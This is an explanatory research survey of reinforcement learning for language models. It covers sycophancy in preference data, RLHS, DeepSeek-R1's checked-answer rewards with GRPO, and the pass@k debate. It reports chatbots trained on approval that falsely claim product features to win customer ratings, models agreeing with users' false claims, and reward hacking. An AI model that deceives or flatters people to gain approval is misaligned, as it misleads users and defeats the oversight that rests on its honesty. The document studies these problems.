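Training on approval may also teach a model to make wrong answers more convincing. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) among recent evidence of reward hacking in language models.

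In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker preference for agreement than this explanation of sycophancy might suggest. They used a language model to grade how far responses endorsed users' claims, and its judgements matched human ones in about 92% of test cases. In all three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result, and much of the preference for agreement concerned valid claims, where agreement was appropriate.

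The preference for agreeable responses depended on the source of the judgements. For false claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable response had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own prompts. It had a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries and aims to represent diverse values. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is more like the Chatbot Arena votes, which makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible.

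Reinforcement learning can amplify a modest preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony instructions rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using instructions that either emphasised a value or favoured its opposite. After 10 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained to favour the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had picked 20 values likely to cause sycophancy, and values picked at random had mixed effects.

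They also tested 14 released models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 prompts designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. When the models had no information about the user, the rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate for every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus, 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini and 7.0 on average. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect. The profiles and prompts were synthetic, so these rates do not measure how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

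### Judging after the outcome

If raters approve of bad advice because its consequences are still in the future, they could wait and judge it afterwards. Liang and colleagues developed this idea into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). Their argument is that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can change that prediction. In simplified form, the two kinds of judgement are

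$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim w}[U(s)],$$

where $U(s)$ is the benefit the person can expect if the world is in state $s$, $b$ is the person's belief about the world after reading the advice, and $w$ is a simulator's estimate. A false claim that a television has 8K resolution can raise the first value by changing $b$. It cannot raise the second in this way if the simulator's estimate does not depend on what the model said.

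Their main experiment simulated a shop. A customer chooses among three products, and only the chatbot can see all their features. Buying nothing gives a true utility of 0, and buying a product that lacks a required feature gives −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one example, the customer needs an 8K television. Option A has 8K and costs \$1,860, B costs \$1,010 but its resolution is unspecified, and C has 8K and costs \$1,438. Buying C gives a utility of 1, and buying A gives $1438/1860$, or about 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely said that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. The one trained with RLHS recommended C.

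No people supplied the training feedback. Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations with different shops. For ordinary RLHF, it chose straight after the conversations. For RLHS, it first learned whether the purchased product met the customer's requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and used them with both DPO and PPO. These are the results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B:

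| Training | Customer's rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate judgement | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate judgement | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, outcome simulated by the smaller Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate judgements, ratings were almost perfect, but customers would have been better off buying nothing. PPO optimised approval more strongly than DPO and did more harm to customers.

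Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who read pre-generated responses and made pretend purchases. Their immediate ratings were similar, averaging 3.74 out of 5 for RLHF and 3.69 for RLHS. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65 for RLHF but was 3.71 for RLHS. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for RLHF and 23% for RLHS. True utility averaged −0.16 for RLHF and 0.43 for RLHS.

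### What the simulation leaves out

RLHS removes the reward for false claims that the simulated outcome exposes, but other forms of deception can remain. In one failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost \$950 and B cost \$770. The RLHS-trained chatbot said that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome would confirm that A had adjustable racks without revealing that B was cheaper. Liang and colleagues also tested an "oracle" version that shows the evaluator all the relevant information, but real customers rarely receive that much.

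The simulation also has to run far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after $N$ steps, the resulting error in comparing two outcomes is at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$ when rewards range from 0 to 1. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The limit covers only the error from omitting consequences that arrive after the simulation ends, not errors in the simulator's predictions of earlier ones.

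Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes give the chatbot no incentive to deceive, because those mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. This removes one kind of exploitation, but the chatbot can still learn to recommend whatever the simulator wrongly predicts will turn out well. Gao and colleagues' proxy has the same weakness. In the shop task, the smaller simulator was less accurate but still produced a positive utility. However, that task had only three products and a complete list of their features.

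No such list exists for many of the conversations that worried OpenAI, such as those where the model encouraged impulsive actions or reinforced someone's anger. A simulator would have to predict how a particular person's life would change over weeks or months. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This avoids the need for a simulator but still relies on users' opinions. If the model confirms a user's false belief, the user may stay satisfied for as long as they hold it.

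## DeepSeek-R1 and rewards from checked answers

A program can score a response to a mathematics problem by comparing its final answer with a known one, without a rater or a simulated customer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two language models trained largely with rewards of this kind, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, and described them in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a revised account in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), an outside researcher called R1 "quite influential" among people who work on AI.

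### The starting model and its reward

Both models began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning because the researchers suspected that imitating human solutions would limit what the model tried. But the pre-training text already contained many examples of reasoning. Guo and colleagues explain in their supplement that its 14.8 trillion tokens included a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say the mathematics and code enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

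During training, the model received a short fixed prompt with instructions to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but no advice on how to reason. The reward was an equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a format score. To score accuracy on a mathematics problem, a program found the final answer in a set place, such as a box, and compared it with the stored answer. For a programming problem, a program ran the model's code against test cases. The format score depended on whether the reasoning was inside its tags.

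Here the whole response is one action, at first limited to 32,768 tokens, and the environment returns only a score. The model had no calculator or search engine while it reasoned.

R1-Zero's reward included no learned reward model. According to Guo and colleagues, such models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes extra computation. DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score intermediate steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and that using a model to judge them would inevitably lead to reward hacking. Process reward models were still good at ranking finished responses.

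### Scoring a response against its group

PPO's value function is usually about as large as the policy itself, and long reasoning makes its predictions less reliable, since the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and gives response $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

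Suppose 2 of 8 responses are correct, and a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}$, or about 0.43. Each correct response receives an advantage of $0.75/0.43$, or about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct responses and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones. The advantages depend on how many responses succeed:

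| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight responses fail, each reward for correctness equals the mean and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. It can still learn the format if some of the responses use the tags and others do not. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 will contain a correct response.

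GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but applies the KL penalty by adding an estimate of the divergence directly to the loss. Guo and colleagues point out that applying the penalty at every token, as InstructGPT did, may discourage long responses. For R1-Zero, the penalty's weight was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's drift but did not keep it close to the pre-trained model.

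In a test on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common setting of $\lambda=0.95$, but came close to it at $\lambda=1$, where errors in later value estimates no longer affect a token's advantage. GRPO was more practical because it needed less tuning and one fewer large network.

Researchers have since corrected several side effects of GRPO's formula. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. In a group of eight, a problem solved once has about 66% of the total weight of one solved four times, compared with 44% without the division. The original formula also averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so each token in a wrong response of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong response of 100, which can encourage long wrong answers.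 A variant called Dr. GRPO removes both the division and this averaging. Another, DAPO, discards groups whose responses are all right or all wrong, samples more to replace them, and raises the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. GSPO applies clipping to the probability of the whole response rather than to each token.

DeepSeek set the clipping limit $\epsilon$ to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, compared with 0.2 for InstructGPT, because a low limit removed the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse.

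### Longer responses and higher scores

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each, or about 5.3 million responses, compared with 256,000 in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, its average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%.

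The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. Guo and colleagues attribute this growth solely to the model's own adaptation. But accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. A response cut off before its answer earns no accuracy reward, so the old limit had probably caused some long attempts to fail.

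The original preprint reports that R1-Zero scored 71.0% on AIME and 73.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, whereas the *Nature* paper reports 77.9% and 75.8%. A second version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2026, uses the *Nature* figures. All three give R1's AIME score as 79.8%, so the extra stages used for R1 seem to add 8.8 points in the original preprint but only 1.9 in the later versions. The 71.0% figure is still cited, for example in a survey by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*.

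### The stages added for R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the pre-trained model and trained it in four stages.

DeepSeek-R1's training began with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples of long reasoning, some of them edited from R1-Zero's output. A round of reinforcement learning followed, with the same checks plus a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance, since the accuracy check ignores which language the reasoning is in.

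The researchers then sampled several responses per problem from this model and kept the correct ones to build a set of about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the whole set. They finished with another round of reinforcement learning, which combined checked answers with learned reward models for general requests.

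Guo and colleagues report scores after each stage:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | First SFT | First RL | Second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics olympiad (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
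| AlpacaEval 2.0, preference of a model judge (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero remained better than R1 on the Chinese olympiad, so the added stages made the model worse at some mathematics, though they helped elsewhere. Imitation also accounts for a surprising amount of the improvement. The pre-trained model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems at the start of R1-Zero's training, and imitating a few thousand examples was enough to raise this to 59.0%. Some of these examples came from R1-Zero, however, so imitation passed on some of what R1-Zero had learned through reinforcement learning.

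A test with a smaller model, Qwen-32B, gave a similar result. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME. A model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's 800,000 examples scored 72.6%. Checking answers helped mainly when a model could already find good solutions, and a weaker model learned more from copying a stronger model's solutions than from searching for its own.

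### What agreement with a stored answer leaves out

R1-Zero's accuracy reward is outcome-based, a term used in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For a mathematics problem, the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the stored one, not on the steps that led to it. If the stored answer is wrong, the reward favours responses that give the same wrong answer.

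Liu and colleagues write that verifiable rewards encourage "reliably correct and logically sound solutions". That is reasonable for a program that verifies a formal proof, because it checks every step, but it does not follow for a program that only compares final answers. Clay and colleagues use an AIME problem on the number of pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 that satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The left side factors into $(4x-3y)(3x+2y)$, so the solutions lie on two lines, with 51 on one and 67 on the other. Both lines contain $(0,0)$, which leaves 117 pairs. Suppose a response omits $(0,0)$ from the first line and counts 50 pairs there, then adds 67 without checking whether the lines share a point. The two mistakes cancel, and the response receives full marks, as would one that repeated 117 from a memorized web page.

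Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, while pass@K counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts gives the right answer. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2025) discuss the finding that some models improve on pass@1 but not on pass@K after training with rewards from checked answers, which has led to a dispute about whether the training adds new abilities. They hypothesize that a pre-trained model may reach some correct answers through faulty reasoning, which pass@K would still count as successes. Even if faulty reasoning produces the right answer only 2% of the time, at least one of 64 attempts will be right about 73% of the time.

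Higher accuracy after training does not prove that rewarding correct answers improved the model's reasoning. Clay and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which random or incorrect rewards improved the mathematics scores of Qwen models.

The check also contains no information about the world beyond the problem. If a question is about two trains, the check compares the model's answer with a stored number rather than with observations of real trains. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about twice the 39.2% scored by DeepSeek-V3, a chat model made from the same pre-trained model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, R1 scored only 30.1%, compared with 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3.

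Programming problems are a partial exception, because the reward depends on what happens when the code runs. But the tests cover only the inputs someone chose, and the model receives the result as a score after it has finished, too late to revise its program.

### Rubrics and model judges

For many requests, a program can't check a response by matching it to a stored answer. The smallest extension of the method keeps the stored answer but has a language model compare the response with it. DeepSeek did this for some of the reasoning examples in R1's second round of supervised fine-tuning, giving DeepSeek-V3 both the correct answer and the response to judge. The model can accept a correct answer that is worded differently from the stored one.

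Rubric rewards replace the stored answer with a list of criteria. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the response meets each one. If $c_k$ is 1 when it meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, a common form of the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose a user wants a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The rubric might require the date when the heating failed (weight 1), a deadline for the repair (weight 2) and a polite tone (weight 1). A rude letter with both dates scores 0.75. GRPO can compare this score with those of other letters, just as it compares the scores of checked answers. Partial marks also make it less likely that every response in a group receives the same reward.

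A rubric makes the standard explicit, but what counts as polite still depends on the judge, which learned this from text and earlier training. The policy can therefore learn wording that scores well without improving the letter, as with any learned reward model. The criteria can also be poor. For example, the social harmony instructions in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues rewarded a model for leaving users' mistakes uncorrected.

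R1's final stage shows how much a learned reward can change a model. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses compared by DeepSeek-V3. It had V3 judge each pair four times, varied the order of the responses, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset so that the reward model would not favour responses just for being longer. The helpfulness model assessed only the final summary that users read, while a separate safety model also assessed the reasoning.

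In this stage, R1's score rose from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on Arena-Hard, another test of general requests. The stage also included checked answers, but the earlier round that relied on them had raised the AlpacaEval score by only 5.7 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 3.8. The learned rewards therefore probably produced most of the improvement. GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks, so the scores show that training on one language model's preferences also improved ratings by another. They are weaker evidence that people found the responses more useful.

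The safety reward led R1 to refuse some questions on a Chinese version of SimpleQA. R1 scored 63.7%, but according to the preprint, it could have exceeded 70% without safety training.

DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of this stage's 1,700 steps because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that it was feasible to add these rewards only after the earlier stages had established the model's reasoning.

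## The target-string experiment and the limits set by the pre-trained model

A model has to produce a correct response before training can reward it, so R1-Zero could only build on problems that it sometimes solved. Clay and colleagues examined how often a correct response has to occur. The behaviour they picked was writing the film quotation "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get", whose probability they could measure and alter.

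They made two altered versions of each of four Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They raised the quotation's probability in one version by fine-tuning it on a mixture of one-fifth this quotation and four-fifths other film lines, which helped keep the model from forgetting everything else. They lowered the probability in the other by reversing the training loss. They then trained every version with reinforcement learning. A response containing the exact quotation earned 1, minus up to 0.5 for extra text, and any other response earned 0.

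| Model | Raised version, before and after RL | Unaltered version, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% |

The versions with lowered probability all started at 0.00% and stayed there. The starting probability mattered more than the size of the network. The unaltered 8-billion-parameter model learned nothing, while a model about a fifth as large learned the quotation almost perfectly after fine-tuning had raised the quotation's probability. Clay and colleagues interpret this as evidence that coverage matters, meaning the extent to which the starting model already gives useful probability to good responses.

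### Why a small difference at the start matters

Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 training steps and then improved rapidly. Qwen3-1.7B reached a final rate of 10.0%, about twenty times its starting rate, though Clay and colleagues write that it failed entirely.

Suppose, as an illustration, that training samples eight responses at a time. The chance that at least one contains the quotation is

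$$1-(1-0.035)^8\approx 25\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-(1-0.005)^8\approx 4\%$$

for starting probabilities of 3.5% and 0.5%. GRPO would learn about the quotation from one group in four in the first case and one in 25 in the second.

Early successes also make later ones more likely. Suppose a single adjustable score determines the probability $p$ of the quotation. A policy-gradient step then changes the score, on average, in proportion to $p(1-p)$. A small change in the score changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $[p(1-p)]^2$. This rate is about 46 times as high at 3.5% as at 0.5%. In this simplified model, reaching 50% takes about six times as many steps from the lower start. Qwen3-1.7B may therefore have been near the beginning of the same curve when training stopped, though it also differs from Qwen2-7B in size and design.

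A response can have a measured rate of 0.00% and still have a nonzero probability. Clay and colleagues drew 10,000 samples, and a response with a probability of one in 50,000 would usually not appear among them. Training with eight samples per step would take about 6,000 steps on average to produce that response for the first time.

### Partial credit

Clay and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one to give the model a signal before its first success. The reward is $\max(0,1-D/n)$, where $n$ is the length of the longer text and $D$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the response into the target. A response that lacks only the final word, "get", needs four insertions to match the 68-character target, so it earns about 0.94.

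With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. The unaltered Qwen3-8B stayed at zero. The version of Qwen3-1.7B with a raised starting probability wrote the exact quotation less often after training with graded rewards than with the all-or-nothing reward, probably because near misses received almost the full reward.

The parallel experiment used one AIME problem, in which the task is to count certain pairs of whole numbers and the correct answer is 117. For the graded reward, a 32-billion-parameter model judged which of five derivation steps a response had completed. The steps were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The correct answer earned 1, and 118, which results from counting the pair $(0,0)$ twice, earned 0.6. The judge subtracted points for repeated steps, since the model being trained could otherwise collect credit by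 restating easy ones.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the AIME problem | Raised | Unaltered | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.92% | 0.00% |
| After all-or-nothing reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0.00% |
| After graded reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0.00% |

The unaltered model began at 3.92% and stalled at about 10% under the all-or-nothing reward, but Qwen2-7B learned the film quotation from a slightly lower start. Initial probability alone doesn't determine the outcome. A correct derivation can take many forms, and rewarding one may do little to make the others more likely. The figures are rough because each comes from only 128 samples, so 3.92% represents five correct responses.

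With graded rewards, the model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one used for fine-tuning. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviours that the starting model almost never produces. But the models that succeeded started with success rates of about 0.5% and 4%, and every model that started at 0.00% stayed there, whichever reward it received. The lowered AIME model's average reward rose to about 0.6, the score for completing all five steps or answering 118, so it recovered much of the method without the answer. The graded reward also contained much of the solution, because the researchers knew the derivation and wrote the five steps for this one problem. They tested the model on the same problem it had trained on.

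### Many attempts at the same problem

The dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes existing ones more likely rests largely on pass@k scores. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a pre-trained model solves each of ten problems on 2% of attempts. After training, it solves eight of them on 60% of attempts and never solves the other two. Its average pass@1 has risen from 2% to 48%, but its pass@256 has fallen from over 99% to 80%.

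In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models trained on checked answers with their starting models, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

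In a controlled run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
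| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Five other algorithms gave similar results after the same amount of training. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Sampling 32 responses per problem instead of 8 helped slightly but did not close the gap.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to school mathematics problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The pre-trained model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the model trained with reinforcement learning did so for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although the check covered few problems.

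Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, the pre-trained model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. A trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a range of programming problems for which they list results, the trained model failed to solve four that the pre-trained model had solved, and solved one that it had not. They conclude that the training they studied makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding fundamentally new ones. They leave open whether much more training would change this.

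### New solutions and lost ones

Replies to this conclusion drew on results from longer training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL, a 2025 method, kept extending the set of problems a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others. *What Broke & Why* describes ProRL-style training as running longer than usual, covering a wider range of tasks, and periodically replacing the reference model. The paper's own shorter runs mostly strengthened existing behaviour, a finding it limits to the methods it tested.

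A long period of failure followed by sudden success may be another sign of new ability, but it isn't enough evidence on its own. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found this pattern in models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, on tasks that included writing programs to simulate bouncing balls, and interpreted it as the discovery of new strategies. Qwen2-7B also went through a plateau and a sudden rise when it was trained on the film quotation, although it had already written the quotation 3.5% of the time before training.

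Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that, after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 0.1% to 1%, its pass@256 rises from about 23% to 92%. If the success rate rises from 12.5% to 90%, pass@256 hardly changes because it was already almost 100%. When training samples eight responses per problem, that is too few to distinguish a 0.1% success rate from a 1% rate, and most updates go to problems where at least one response has succeeded. Those updates cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but they still concentrate the model's probability on fewer kinds of solution.

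Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 problems. Averaged over two harder benchmarks, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model could solve some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the starting model had solved.

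When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on both of these benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from such groups, so they gave each wrong response a reward of −1, which lowers its probability and leaves more for other responses. A refined version of this approach gives most of its weight to problems with few or no successes:

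| Benchmark | Starting model, pass@1 / pass@256 | Refined method, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% / 96.2% | 75.6% / 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% / 78.5% | 37.1% / 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% / 80.9% | 37.1% / 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% / 53.3% | 9.9% / 63.3% |

The method avoided the usual loss of coverage on all four benchmarks but clearly expanded it only on AIME, where ten percentage points amount to three problems.

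Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, obtained similar results with a 3-billion-parameter model. Its pass@128 on OlympiadBench started at 68.8%. It was 66.4% after training on easy problems, 67.9% after training on the full dataset and 69.9% after training on hard problems. When they extended the training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it kept rising on problems the starting model had never solved. The overall fall therefore came from forgetting easier problems.

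In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO lost 6.3% of problems that its starting model could solve and gained 5.4%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems the starting model solves only rarely. Training can settle on a common wrong approach before sampling the rare correct one.

### Where the claims conflict

Several of these findings are compatible. A model's pass@1 can rise while its pass@256 falls, and a model can learn to solve new problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of old ones. Clay and colleagues present their graded-reward result as a challenge to Yue and colleagues, but Yue and colleagues studied rewards for final answers. Clay and colleagues also found that models with little coverage learned poorly from that kind of reward.

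Researchers disagree over whether training on final answers ever gives a model abilities it didn't already have. Yue and colleagues describe the trained model's abilities as bounded by those of the pre-trained model, while Chen and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues report newly solvable problems. The answer depends partly on what counts as unsolvable. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has about a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a success after training doesn't show that the starting model could never have solved it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts.

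Improving existing skills can also make a practically impossible solution common. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 12% of the time. Training on shorter problems could raise the accuracy of the individual steps, even if the model never saw the long solution. Whether this creates a new ability or strengthens an existing one depends on whether any nonzero chance of success counts as an ability, or only success within a realistic number of attempts.

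*Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes asking what training can do for a model given its individual skills and how often it already combines them into complete solutions. In its synthetic experiments, rewards for final outcomes helped only models that could already reach some complete solutions. Models that had mastered the separate skills but never combined them needed supervised examples of the combination first. This fits the film quotation, where fine-tuning produced the first successes and reinforcement learning then made them frequent.

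Evidence about models' internal representations is harder to apply to the dispute. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training on checked answers changed models' outputs without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors. This supports the view that training mainly strengthens existing behaviour, at least in arithmetic. But a model with unchanged representations could still produce solutions that it hardly ever wrote before training.

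### Gains from random rewards

If training only makes existing solutions more likely, it may sometimes help even when the reward contains no information. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen models improved when trained with random or incorrect rewards, but the gains did not carry over consistently to other model families. Clay and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the prompts used in training as well as on the model.

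They gave each response a random reward between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained on 100 mathematics prompts, but when trained on 10,000 varied conversation prompts, it improved very little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. They argue that a model samples its most probable responses most often, so random rewards reinforce those responses most often. On a narrow set of mathematics prompts, a model that already favours correct answers becomes more consistent. On varied prompts, the rewards reinforce arbitrary behaviour, and the model's output becomes more random.

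The same training on a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, shows that narrow prompts can also harm a model. With 100 mathematics prompts, the model's output became slightly less varied, as with Qwen, but its score on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32% by step 400. Its scores on general knowledge and following instructions fell by only 2 or 3 points. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed at around the same step.

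These results support a role for the prompts, but the explanation is incomplete. A frequent response receives below-average random rewards as often as above-average ones, so on average the updates should cancel. Something else, such as accumulated chance changes or the algorithm's clipping, must push the model in one direction. The narrow and broad conditions also differ in the number of prompts and how often each repeats. Clay and colleagues attribute much of the narrowing to repetition.

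### How much of the earlier model survives

Reinforcement learning might preserve more of a model than supervised fine-tuning does, because it trains on responses the model already writes, while fine-tuning on someone else's text can require large changes to make improbable tokens probable. *What Broke & Why* reports that most of the change in its runs fell on tokens where the model had been uncertain how to continue, which would leave much of the model's writing unchanged. This evidence is correlational, and the guide did not test the effect of updating only those tokens.

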